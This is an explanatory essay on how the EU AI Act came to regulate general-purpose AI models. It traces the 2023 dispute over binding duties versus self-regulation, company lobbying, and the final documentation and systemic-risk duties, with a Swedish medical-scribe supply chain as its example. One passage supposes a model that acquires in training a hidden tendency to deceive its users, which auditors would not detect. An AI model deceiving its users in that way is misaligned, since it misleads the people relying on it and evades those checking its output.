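# Safety Rules for General-Purpose AI Models and the Case for Weakening Them for Industrial Competitiveness

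## General-purpose AI models and how the European Union makes law about them

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, from drafting letters to writing software, and other companies can build it into their own products. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts safety duties on the developers of the most capable of these models. Some governments and companies want such duties to be light or voluntary because they fear that binding ones will hold back their own AI industry. Others want firm duties because a fault in one very capable model could cause harm across a whole economy.

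### From the model to the hospital

In 2023 most people in the debate called these models "foundation models". The legal definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, mainly requires that a model can perform many distinct tasks competently and can be integrated into many different products. GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, easily meets the first requirement, but software that only sorts X-rays does not.

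Developers train such a model by running it over a very large body of text, measuring how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, that determine its output) until the predictions improve. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying two of them. Engineers use a similar abbreviation, FLOPS, for operations per second, which is a measure of speed.

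Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A computer doing a trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times as much, carries systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* estimates that training at that scale costs tens of millions of euros.

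The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or pays someone else to develop it, and places it on the EU market. This applies whether the provider charges for the model or gives it away, and wherever its offices are. According to *Recital 97* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. Some providers let anyone download the model, while others keep it on their own servers and sell access through an API, a connection that lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive answers. A company that builds its product on someone else's model is a downstream company. The organisation that then uses the product in its work is the deployer. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, gives the example of a hospital with a diagnostic tool.

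Swedish healthcare has a real example of such a chain. Clinicians at Capio, a large care company, use an AI scribe from Tandem Health, a Stockholm software firm that is much smaller than its suppliers. The scribe transcribes the consultation and drafts a note, which the clinician corrects and approves. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, 2026) reports that 1,295 clinicians used it in hospitals and primary care between April 2024 and October 2025. Tandem Health's *Sub-Processors*, a list of the companies that handle personal data for it, includes Microsoft's cloud service Azure as a supplier of computing infrastructure and "AI models". It is less certain which model Tandem uses. AI Expert Network, a website about AI in business, names GPT-4, but Tandem may well have changed models since. If the website is right, the chain runs from OpenAI through Microsoft's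 cloud to Tandem, and then to Capio's clinicians.

Tandem Health says more than 10,000 healthcare organisations are its customers, while Microsoft, which has its own reasons to advertise the product, says over 1,000 use it every day. Any number of other companies can build on the same model, for law firms, banks or schools. If the model tends to invent plausible details, all of these companies have to deal with the problem at once. Tandem can check the output, but it cannot see how the developer trained the model. The European Commission's *Recital 101* says providers carry a particular responsibility because the companies further down need a good understanding of the model, and only the provider can supply it.

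Tandem is very unlikely to become a provider itself, with a provider's duties, by adapting a model to Swedish medical notes. Under the European Commission's guidelines, that happens only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a third is over 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost millions of euros.

### Rules for the model and rules for its use

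Legislators can regulate a model itself, regardless of how it is later used, or they can regulate particular uses of any model. The AI Act does both. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery among the uses classed as high-risk.

Rules on use suit the risk that the scribe leaves a patient's drug allergy out of a note, because the people who can catch the error work at Tandem and in the hospital. The scribe counts as a medical device in EU law, and Sanmark describes a compulsory review period before a note can enter the patient's record and monthly audits for invented or missing content. OpenAI could not carry out these checks from California. The safeguards are imperfect, though. The researchers set aside 138,196 notes without any recorded editing, and they could not tell whether clinicians had used those notes unchanged,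 edited them later in the record system or thrown them away.

Rules on use work much less well for a model that has developed a tendency to deceive its users. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that this tendency would arise during training and that users would have little ability to detect it. An auditor in Stockholm who checks notes for missing allergies is not looking for deception and would not know how to find it.

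Rules on the model itself suit risks such as help with biological weapons, because someone who wants such a weapon will not comply with rules on permitted uses. The provider can test the model for dangerous knowledge before release and build in safeguards. Acting before release matters most for models that anyone can download, since users can remove the safeguards and the provider cannot recall the copies. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, argued more generally that a system like ChatGPT has too many end uses to count, so regulators cannot keep up with the more extreme risks by regulating each use separately.

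Testing before release covers only what the testers think of. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) asks how anyone could predict what a system might do with a tool that did not exist when the regulator certified it. A model that is harmless in a chat window may do damage once a downstream company connects it to a payment system, and rules that apply only to the model will not address that damage.

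Commentators disagree about whether rules on AI models or rules on their uses burden industry less. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2024), argued for regulating uses. He said that the maker of a general tool can no more guarantee harmless use than the maker of a web browser can, and that if the law holds the maker liable, only big businesses with large legal teams will make such tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on use can easily turn out heavier because they reach many more people. Their example is a 2025 Texas bill under which a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm "decides" who sees the advertisement. Regulating uses does not necessarily mean regulating less, since it places duties on thousands of companies like Tandem and Capio rather than on the handful of developers who make the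 most capable models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the developer as a company, for instance once it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That would also cover dangers that do not come from any single model, such as the theft of a secret training method. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that the AI Act assumes a fairly straight line from model to system to deployer and barely mentions cloud platforms that host many companies' models. They wrote the paper for a think-tank project supported by Amazon and Microsoft, among others. Microsoft's position in the middle of the Swedish chain supports their criticism.

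### Commission, Council and Parliament

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all EU laws. Two other bodies must then adopt the same text: the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, and the European Parliament, whose 720 members are directly elected. The Council usually decides by a majority that counts both countries and population, so objections from a few large governments carry a lot of weight.

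A parliamentary committee takes charge of each proposal. One political group appoints the rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position and leads its work on the law until the process ends. Each other group appoints a shadow rapporteur. According to the European Parliament's *Overview*, the shadow rapporteur coordinates the group's amendments and represents the group in negotiations with the Council.

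Those negotiations mostly take place in trilogues, closed meetings of representatives of Parliament, Council and Commission. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for the governments (Council of the EU, *The ordinary legislative procedure*). The rapporteur leads Parliament's team, and a committee chair or vice-chair presides over it. The negotiators work from a four-column document, with a column for each institution's position and one for the emerging compromise. The treaties do not mention trilogues, but Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, counted 973 of them in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term.

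Negotiators like trilogues because a small group behind closed doors reaches agreement faster, but this keeps the talks secret. Parliament's team has to report back to its committee, but the EU's court has found that these reports do not make up for the lack of detailed and uniform minutes. Outsiders therefore depend a good deal on leaks and on whatever the participants choose to publish. A trilogue deal is provisional until both Parliament and the Council approve it. Members of Parliament may still propose amendments, but adopting any would reopen the negotiation with the Council, so they have a strong reason to accept the deal as it is.

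### Binding duties, codes of practice and self-regulation

An EU law can impose binding duties on AI providers. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine providers that fail to comply.

A code of practice details how providers can meet their binding duties. Providers choose whether to sign it, but the duties bind them either way. A provider that declines to sign has to show the Commission by some other adequate means that it complies, and one that signs may get credit for its commitments if the Commission sets a fine. Meyers and colleagues use the term "co-regulation" for this general approach, in which the law sets principles and companies work out how to apply them in dialogue with the authorities. They think it can lower the cost of compliance, though it needs extra guidance to limit legal uncertainty.

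Under self-regulation, companies write or adopt the rules for themselves, and the law attaches no penalty to a breach, or only a delayed one. For example, if reporting serious incidents is a binding duty, a provider that hides an incident breaks the law, and a code of practice can spell out how soon it must report and in what form. Under self-regulation, the provider has only promised to report, and if it keeps quiet it risks its reputation and perhaps its customers. Self-regulation has one advantage, which is speed. A company can rewrite its own rules in a week, while an amendment to an EU law has to go through the Commission, the Council and Parliament.

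### What "competitiveness" can mean

The AI Act's purposes include both support for innovation and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, according to its first article as amended in July 2026 and reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. Meyers and colleagues describe the Act as a focal point in the debate about Europe's competitiveness. People in that debate use "competitiveness" to mean at least four different things, and they shift between those meanings.

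People who argue for competitiveness often mean the survival of domestic model developers. Safety duties for the most capable models directly affect that survival, at least for European companies that train such models. Some compliance costs are the same however much a company sells, so they burden a small provider more than a large one. But American and Chinese providers that sell in the EU have the same duties there.

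Competitiveness can also mean adoption, or how widely and how well the rest of the economy uses AI. Capio is a success in this sense, whoever built the model. The clinicians in Sanmark's survey estimated that a note took them 4.72 minutes with the scribe and 6.69 without it. The true saving may be smaller, because the 177 respondents were committed users reporting from memory and some of the study's co-authors work for Tandem. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that advocates of rules on the model expect them to help adoption by concentrating the burden on developers and leaving users free. But such rules could also reduce adoption if they led a provider to keep its best model out of the EU.

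A finance minister may be thinking of investment in start-ups, research laboratories and data centres. The owner's nationality need not matter, since an American company that builds a data centre in Sweden adds to the total just as a Swedish one would.

If competitiveness means independence from foreign suppliers, the Swedish chain looks weak. All the processing takes place on infrastructure inside the EU, according to Sanmark, but the supplier is Microsoft, and Tandem would be exposed if Microsoft raised its prices or the US government restricted exports.

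These aims can conflict. A rule that drove an American model off the European market would slow adoption, but it might help a European developer and reduce dependence. The American data centre in Sweden increases both investment and dependence. A safety duty may therefore harm competitiveness in one sense but not another, and evidence of harm has to concern the sense being claimed. The time saved in Swedish clinics, for example, is not evidence that a European model developer needs an exemption, because the clinics can save the same time with an American model.

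## 2021 to November 2023: duties for model developers are proposed, then opposed

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act set rules for uses of AI and almost none for general-purpose models. The draft banned a few applications, put strict duties on high-risk ones and left most other AI unregulated. A company that trained a model without any particular use in mind had no duties for the model itself. Reuters' *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (2023) reports that the 108-page draft mentions the word "chatbot" only once.

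This design suited most AI products of the time. The maker of CV-sorting software generally trained it to sort CVs, so a rule on recruitment reached the people who understood the software. A general-purpose model is not trained for one particular use, so the same rule may not reach the people who understand the model. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, adds that a list of prohibited and high-risk uses is too static because the newest models can learn new tasks.

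National governments took up the problem before Parliament did. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, trace it through three Council presidencies. In 2021, the Slovenian presidency added an article under which a general-purpose system would trigger duties only once someone sold or used it for an application that the Act covered. The French presidency proposed some duties for systems that might end up in high-risk uses, and the Czech presidency then proposed applying all the high-risk duties to those systems. The text that the governments adopted in late 2022 applied only some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems and left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*.

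Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, blames the delay on large technology companies that wanted downstream companies to carry the duties. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a federation of small technology companies, had already objected to that idea in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*. It asked for duties to be shared along the whole supply chain, because its members rent large models through APIs and cannot afford to train their own.

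### ChatGPT and Article 28b

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, while Parliament was still working on its position. Two committees shared responsibility for the law, so it had two rapporteurs, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache and the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei. Tudorache said he was more afraid of Big Brother than of the Terminator, and as late as February 2023 he told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth.

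By March the two rapporteurs wanted to class any system that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, replied that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". He had a point, since some uses, such as asking a chatbot for a birthday poem, rarely put anyone in danger. Over 11 days in April the negotiators settled on a separate category, the foundation model, with its own duties. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, told Reuters that the compromise was "innovation-friendly" because it required transparency and quality without the high-risk label. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

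Article 28b set out the new duties, and its full text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legal texts. Every provider of a foundation model had to meet them before release, whether it sold the model, built it into a product or gave it away under an open-source licence. The article had no compute threshold and no exemption for small companies.

The first duty required a provider to show that it had identified and reduced the risks it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and basic rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law. The provider also had to document any risks it could not remove. The second required the provider to train only on datasets that it had examined for suitability and bias.

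The third duty required the model to have "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout its life. The text listed evaluation with independent experts as one way to check this. Interpretability is how well people can understand why a model produces an output, and corrigibility is how readily they can correct or stop it. In 2023 there was no agreed measure of either for large language models, so a provider could not have known what level was appropriate.

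The remaining four duties were more ordinary. Providers had to:

- reduce energy use and waste, once the EU had published standards for this, and make it possible to log the model's consumption;
- write technical documentation and intelligible instructions, so that downstream companies could meet their own duties, and keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years;
- run a quality management system, with some freedom to experiment in how they did so;
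- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of models for generating text, images, audio or video also had to tell people they were dealing with an AI system, train the model with safeguards against illegal content, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

Two neighbouring articles would have helped downstream companies directly. One would have required a foundation model's provider to give documentation, and technical access or other help, to any company that built the model into a high-risk system. The other would have voided unfair contract terms that a larger supplier imposed on a small firm, such as a clause excluding the supplier's liability for gross negligence. A company the size of Tandem Health, the Swedish maker of the medical scribe, has little chance of persuading Microsoft to drop such a clause.

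Article 28b's obligations were heaviest for independent developers. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023), by an organisation that works on open-source policy, calls them impossible for independent open-source developers to meet, because these developers often lack the money and staff. Open Future still supported binding rules. In July, it and several partners, including the code-hosting site GitHub, proposed basic duties for all foundation models and heavier ones only for models that well-funded commercial providers deploy at scale.

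### The company letter

On 30 June 2023, more than 150 executives published an open letter against Parliament's text. Shin (2023), in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'*, names the heads of Siemens and Renault and Meta's chief AI scientist among the signatories. All three founders of Mistral, a Paris start-up then a few weeks old, also signed.

The *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* warns that anyone developing or implementing foundation models would face disproportionate costs and liability, which would drive innovative companies abroad and lead investors to withdraw their money. It predicts that this would create a "critical productivity gap" with the United States. The signatories gave no figures for these claims. Most of them ran companies that would use models, such as the supermarket chain Carrefour and the food company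 Danone. Article 28b placed few duties on users, though it did cover companies that specialised someone else's model into a generative system. The other companies would have been harmed only indirectly, if they had fewer models to choose from or had to pay more for them.

The signatories were also less opposed to regulation than the letter's opening suggests. They wrote that safety testing before the release of new models, a duty of care in development and labels on AI-generated content "must be enforced", so the letter does not support doing without binding duties. They objected to writing the details into law. They wanted broad legal principles, with an EU-level expert body to adapt the implementation as the technology changed.

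### The tiered approach

Spain held the Council's presidency in the second half of 2023, and in October it proposed sorting foundation models into tiers. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes the plan that negotiators received before their 24 October trilogue. All foundation models would be subject to transparency duties, and "very capable" ones, identified by their training compute, to additional duties. A third set of rules would cover general-purpose systems with very large numbers of registered users.

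Parliament's side was willing to compromise. The day before the trilogue, Tudorache said of the foundation-model rules, "I don't see any scenario in which it disappears", and added that the open question was which models they should cover (Fleming-Jones, in *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*). According to Kohn and van Neerven, Parliament gave up on applying the same rules to every foundation model at the trilogue, and an agreement then seemed near. The heavier duties would fall mainly on leading providers outside Europe. The Future Society, a think tank cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, expected about ten providers in the top tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

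On 5 November the presidency circulated a draft that would require every provider to document what its model could and could not do and prove that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. The Council still wanted the Commission to define "most powerful" within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the definition in the Act itself. Two days later the presidency added a plan for supervision. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), only the Commission would investigate providers' compliance with some of the duties, and it could demand access to their models.

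### The November walkout

France and Germany then opposed any such tier, with support from Italy, and Parliament's negotiators left a meeting early. Kohn and van Neerven date this to Thursday 9 November and place it in the Council's telecommunications working party. But in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, recalls "last Friday as we in Parliament left the room", which was 10 November. Table.Media (2023), a German news service, also gives Friday, and explains that the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate to negotiate. Friday is better supported. One guess that would account for both dates is that the national officials objected on Thursday, which left the presidency without a mandate the next day.

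Zenner said that on the Friday he would have given the law at most a 10 percent chance of passing. On Wednesday 15 November he put the chance at 50 percent. Tudorache, speaking at the same conference in Brussels, called foundation models the "most difficult" issue and said there were "strong forces at play". Benifei suggested that day that the text could omit the matter and leave it to a future AI body and the Commission's implementing acts. He said this was not the outcome he wanted, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

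Two days later OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within the week. Silicon UK reported that the dismissal gave the stalled talks new urgency.

### What France, Germany and Italy proposed

On 18 November 2023, the governments of Italy, France and Germany circulated a joint "non-paper" (the EU's term for an informal position paper) titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They accepted the AI Act as a whole but argued that it should regulate the application of AI "and not the technology as such". They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and any two-tier approach, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

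The mandatory part is the model card, which developers would write and make available for every foundation model. It would contain the information needed to understand how the model works, what it can do and what its limits are. The governments give examples from existing industry practice: the number of parameters, the intended use and potential limitations, the results of bias studies, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The rest would follow "best practices within the developers community".

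An AI governance body "could" help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies would get an easy way to report a developer who broke the code, and the authority should make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first. A sanction system "could" follow after an observation period, but only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and failed to correct breaches that others had reported, and only after an analysis and an impact assessment.

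So a developer who published no model card would break a rule but face no penalty. The governments also proposed no duty to make a model safer. A developer could truthfully report that red-teaming had found a serious danger, release the model anyway and still comply.

Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) quoted an unnamed parliamentary official who called the paper "a declaration of war". The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. Its text replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", required model cards from all providers and kept extra monitoring duties for models with systemic risk, which would initially be identified by compute. It provided for codes of practice but, according to Kohn and van Neerven, did not mention sanctions.

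On Monday the presidency said it appreciated the three governments' contribution and would keep working for an agreement. Parliament's shadow rapporteurs cancelled that day's meeting, and Table.Media expected no qualified majority for statutory rules in the Council. The three countries held nearly half of the EU's population, so they could block any text with the support of one more government. IAPP's *Countries offer conflicting resolutions on EU AI Act negotiations snag* (2023) reported that Spain's state secretary for AI, Carme Artigas, was open to changing the rules as long as the transparency requirements survived.

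On Tuesday 21 November members of Parliament met representatives of the Council and the Commission without reaching agreement, but the Commission's compromise became the new basis for the talks. National officials discussed foundation models that day and were due to continue on Thursday. At a technical meeting on Monday 27 November, the presidency told Parliament that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* also reports that Parliament's negotiators would accept a code of conduct together with basic information duties for all providers. For models with systemic risk they wanted binding rules on evaluation, testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact. They were willing to let the criteria for such models change with the technology and to exempt fundamental research. The governments'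 ambassadors were to discuss a new mandate on 1 December, five days before the last scheduled trilogue.

### Lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha

France and Germany each had a company to protect. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) describes the German government as an enthusiastic champion of Aleph Alpha, a developer backed by SAP and Bosch. Cédric O, a close ally of President Macron and his minister for digital affairs until 2022, handled lobbying for France's Mistral.

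Most of the figures on this lobbying come from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, 12 times between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended the cabinet's retreat in August. Mistral, with about 20 employees, met the head of the Commission's digital department a little over two months after its founding. Cédric O helped to start the June open letter. A year earlier, as a minister, he had said that "we need more regulation", even if that meant a different framework from the American one.

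American companies lobbied on a much larger scale. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that members of Parliament registered between January and mid-October 2023, 185 of them with companies or trade associations. It also counted 97 meetings held by senior Commission officials, 84 of them with companies or trade associations. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of Parliament, told the Observatory that OpenAI had assured her it did "all they could to ensure safe AI" while asking for flexibility, and that staff from Microsoft's ethics team had pushed for voluntary commitments.

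Corporate Europe Observatory is a campaign group that wants politicians to treat technology companies much as they treat tobacco companies. The counts are probably sound, because they rest largely on public registers and on documents that it and allied groups obtained. Its conclusion that the two start-ups "tipped the scales" is less certain. The German government did adopt the position that Aleph Alpha argued for in its lobbying papers, which was to regulate applications rather than models. But OpenAI and Microsoft had made the same argument earlier, and the Commission had based its 2021 draft on it. A list of meetings cannot show whether Andrulis persuaded the ministers or whether they already agreed with him.

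Aleph Alpha had also backed the European AI Forum's statement of 24 October, which was stricter than the model card requirement that the three governments proposed less than four weeks later. The statement rejected the compute threshold and offered a "middle ground". Developers who published their model, its documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Developers who kept their models closed would have to submit them to red-teaming before release, by outside testers whom the AI Office had vetted, and to independent audits afterwards.

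### The arguments for yielding, and the answers

By the end of November 2023, the two sides were closer than the heated rhetoric suggests. Parliament had accepted tiers and a code of conduct, and the three governments had accepted compulsory documentation. They still disagreed about whether developers of the few most capable models should be required, under threat of a penalty, to test those models and reduce their risks.

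**Risk lies in applications.** The same model can write a wedding speech or rank job applicants, and only the second use can keep someone from getting a job. Rules on uses target harm where it occurs and leave harmless uses free. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said that a place in "the top AI league worldwide" depended on regulating what people do with the technology, not the technology itself (Rinke 2023, *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*). According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google compared the proposed top tier to inspecting how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing the car.

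Voss answered the three governments with "We cannot close our eyes to the risks." Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), by Jascha Bareis, replies more fully that a security gap or bias in one foundation model can spread into every application that other companies build on it. The governments' argument holds for harms that arise from a particular use, such as an unfair ranking of applicants, but they asserted the disputed claim that a model carries no risk of its own without showing it. They also asked for red-teaming results and for the security of foundation models "against abuse", which suggests that a model can be dangerous before anyone has built an application on it. Google's comparison does not help them much either, because a carmaker crash-tests a car before selling it, and red-teaming a model before release is rather similar.

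The objection that **the norms were untested** was strong against Article 28b, which required "appropriate levels" of corrigibility, and had some force against the compute threshold. The European AI Forum argued that the number of operations has no bearing on a model's risk and that lawmakers would have to update the figure constantly. The first claim goes too far, since developers pay for more compute largely because it tends to make models more capable. But compute is a rough measure of risk, and the forum was right that evaluating foundation models was still an unsolved problem.

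Parliament met part of the objection by offering criteria that could change with the technology. Voss added that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". Uncertainty about how to test a model is a good reason to keep the details out of the statute, but not to forgo penalties altogether. Codes of conduct for foundation models were also untested, and a provider that runs no tests at all is easy to recognise without an agreed measure of corrigibility.

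**Fixed costs hurt new entrants.** Mistral, with about 20 employees, would have needed much the same documentation and quality management as Google. Delay may hurt even more than expense, because a model can be out of date within months. O wrote that Parliament's provisions in effect prohibited European language models from emerging. Finextra reported that the trade association DigitalEurope said compliance would cost a start-up well over €300,000. That is about 0.3 percent of the €105 million that Mistral raised four weeks after its founding, but it could ruin a company without such investors.

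The argument largely holds against Article 28b as Parliament adopted it, because the article made no distinction by size. Tiers would have removed most of the problem, and Benifei told ANSA that he was open to narrowing the scope of the rules, but the three governments refused tiers. A European developer that caught up with OpenAI would have entered the top tier, but by then it would also have had the money to train a top-tier model.

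Small businesses were on both sides of this argument. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents more than 45,000 of them, responded to the three governments by backing tiered rules in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*. It said self-regulation would shift the "responsibility of compliance" to downstream companies (Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes*). Every careful company that builds on an untested model would have to do the testing itself.

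The German AI Association (2023) conceded much of this, although, like the three governments, it opposed tiers. On 30 November it wrote that companies using foundation models were in the majority, were often small, and could not manage their liability risk without proper documentation. Without it, they might avoid AI or buy from the large developers who can afford to cover their customers' legal costs, and European developers would lose business either way. The association therefore wanted a clear list of minimum requirements for model developers.

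**Europe would depend on foreign models.** The open letter predicted that states with the most powerful language models would have a "decisive competitive advantage", and that these models would shape European culture as well as the economy. DigitalEurope's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023) said only 8 percent of European companies used AI and barely 3 percent of the world's AI unicorns (start-ups worth over a billion dollars) came from the EU. The fear of dependence is reasonable, given how much a company like Tandem relies on Microsoft.

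This does not show that an exemption would have helped. Neither of DigitalEurope's figures can have been caused by the AI Act, which was not yet in force in 2023, and the figure on AI use has little to do with who trains the models. Kohn and van Neerven noted that American companies were already far ahead in computing resources, funding, data and talent. Those companies would have had to meet the same duties in Europe. The argument for an exemption holds only if Mistral could have caught up with the leading developers without the duties, which its advocates assumed but did not show. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thought it far more likely that Europeans would build applications on American models. Mistral itself agreed a partnership with Microsoft early in 2024.

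### Whether promises are enough

Benifei explained his objections in *Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules* (Briganti, 2023), a report for the Italian news agency ANSA on 23 November. "We are not prepared to accept light self-regulation for the most powerful models," he said. He wanted "clear obligations" that authorities could enforce with sanctions, because he saw "no incentive to respect self-imposed rules" in the three governments' proposal. He also said the events at OpenAI had exposed unstable governance at companies that develop powerful models.

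Many academics took his side. In TU Wien CAIML's *Public Statement on the EU AI Act*, researchers in the Digital Humanism Initiative warned against self-regulation. On 28 November, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that an Act without foundation models would be a "historic failure". Germany's data protection authorities also sided with Parliament that week, Table.Media reported. But Philipp Hacker, a professor of the law and ethics of the digital society, had signed the companies' letter in June.

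Benifei overstated the case when he said there was no incentive to follow the code. A developer that broke it would have risked bad publicity, since the governments wanted suspected violations made public. But the threat of publicity deters only breaches that somebody would notice, and a downstream company cannot easily tell whether a developer skipped a test.

The OpenAI episode showed that control of a leading developer could change hands twice within a week. Whoever is in control can weaken or drop a voluntary commitment, while a legal duty stays in place when the board changes. Some of Parliament's allies drew broader conclusions from the episode, but it did not show that OpenAI had released an unsafe model or that its safety promises were false.

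The three governments had kept sanctions in reserve, but imposing them would have taken a long time. It would have required an observation period, repeated breaches, an impact assessment and then probably new legislation. The AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force.

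## December 2023: the systemic-risk rules and the reasons given for them

The negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models in the first session of the final trilogue, which began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December 2023 and lasted 22 hours. On Friday they turned to police use of facial recognition and other practices that Parliament wanted to ban, and they reached a provisional deal on the whole Act shortly before midnight. Agence Europe thought that Parliament had gained more on models and the Council more on security.

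The deal on models was close to the Commission's compromise of 19 November, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out*. All providers would have to document their models. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers.

### What each side gave up

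France, Germany and Italy gave up their demand for self-regulation of the most capable models. The codes of conduct they had asked for became codes of practice, which help providers comply with binding duties but do not replace them. The closest thing in the Act to their observation period is the year between 2 August 2025, when the duties began to apply, and 2 August 2026, when the Commission could start imposing fines.

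The three governments got a better result for their own companies. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) considered only OpenAI's GPT-4 certain to be above the threshold for the extra duties, though he thought Google's Gemini and one or two others might be. Mistral and Aleph Alpha therefore faced only the lighter duties, and a developer that released its model as open source would have even fewer.

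Parliament gave up most of Article 28b for models below the threshold, including the duties to reduce risks and secure the model. Hacker had signed the companies' letter against Parliament's text, but he called the remaining duties for these models "extremely toothless". He wanted all providers to secure their models, test them with simulated attacks and prevent illegal output.

The European Parliament credited its negotiators with securing the stricter duties for models with systemic risk. It also said they had "insisted" on letting providers use codes of practice until technical standards were ready, so both sides could claim the codes as a success.

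The compute threshold that separates the two groups of models was a compromise. Thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP were under discussion, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the deal on ai-regulation.com. The negotiators chose 10^25, a tenth of the figure that a well-known July 2023 paper had suggested as a simple rule for identifying dangerous models.

Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, complained that night of pressure to "let developers self-regulate". In *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023), he blamed companies "backed by non-EU countries" and did not mention France, Germany or Italy.

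### Duties for every general-purpose model

Article 53 of the final Act contains four duties for providers of general-purpose models. The provider must:

- document how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and give this to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties;
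- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

None of this requires a provider to make a model safer, nor would the three governments' model cards have. But a provider that writes no documentation now risks a fine, and a downstream company such as Tandem Health, the Swedish maker of the medical scribe, gains the right to complain to the AI Office about its supplier.

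Open-source providers need neither the documentation nor the representative if they publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary, because a model's parameters reveal little about the data behind them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define "free and open-source" narrowly. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research use or requires very large companies to ask for separate permission. The exemption also does not apply if the provider hosts the model only on its own website and shows paid advertisements there.

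The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Because a provider cannot recall an open model after releasing it, the European Commission expects that providers may have to assess and reduce the risks beforehand.

Hacker wanted to prohibit the open release of quite capable models, and gave 10^23 FLOP as an example cutoff. The Commission uses the same figure as its rule-of-thumb threshold for a general-purpose model. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. A ban at that level would have ended most open releases of large language models in Europe and seriously harmed small companies that build on them.

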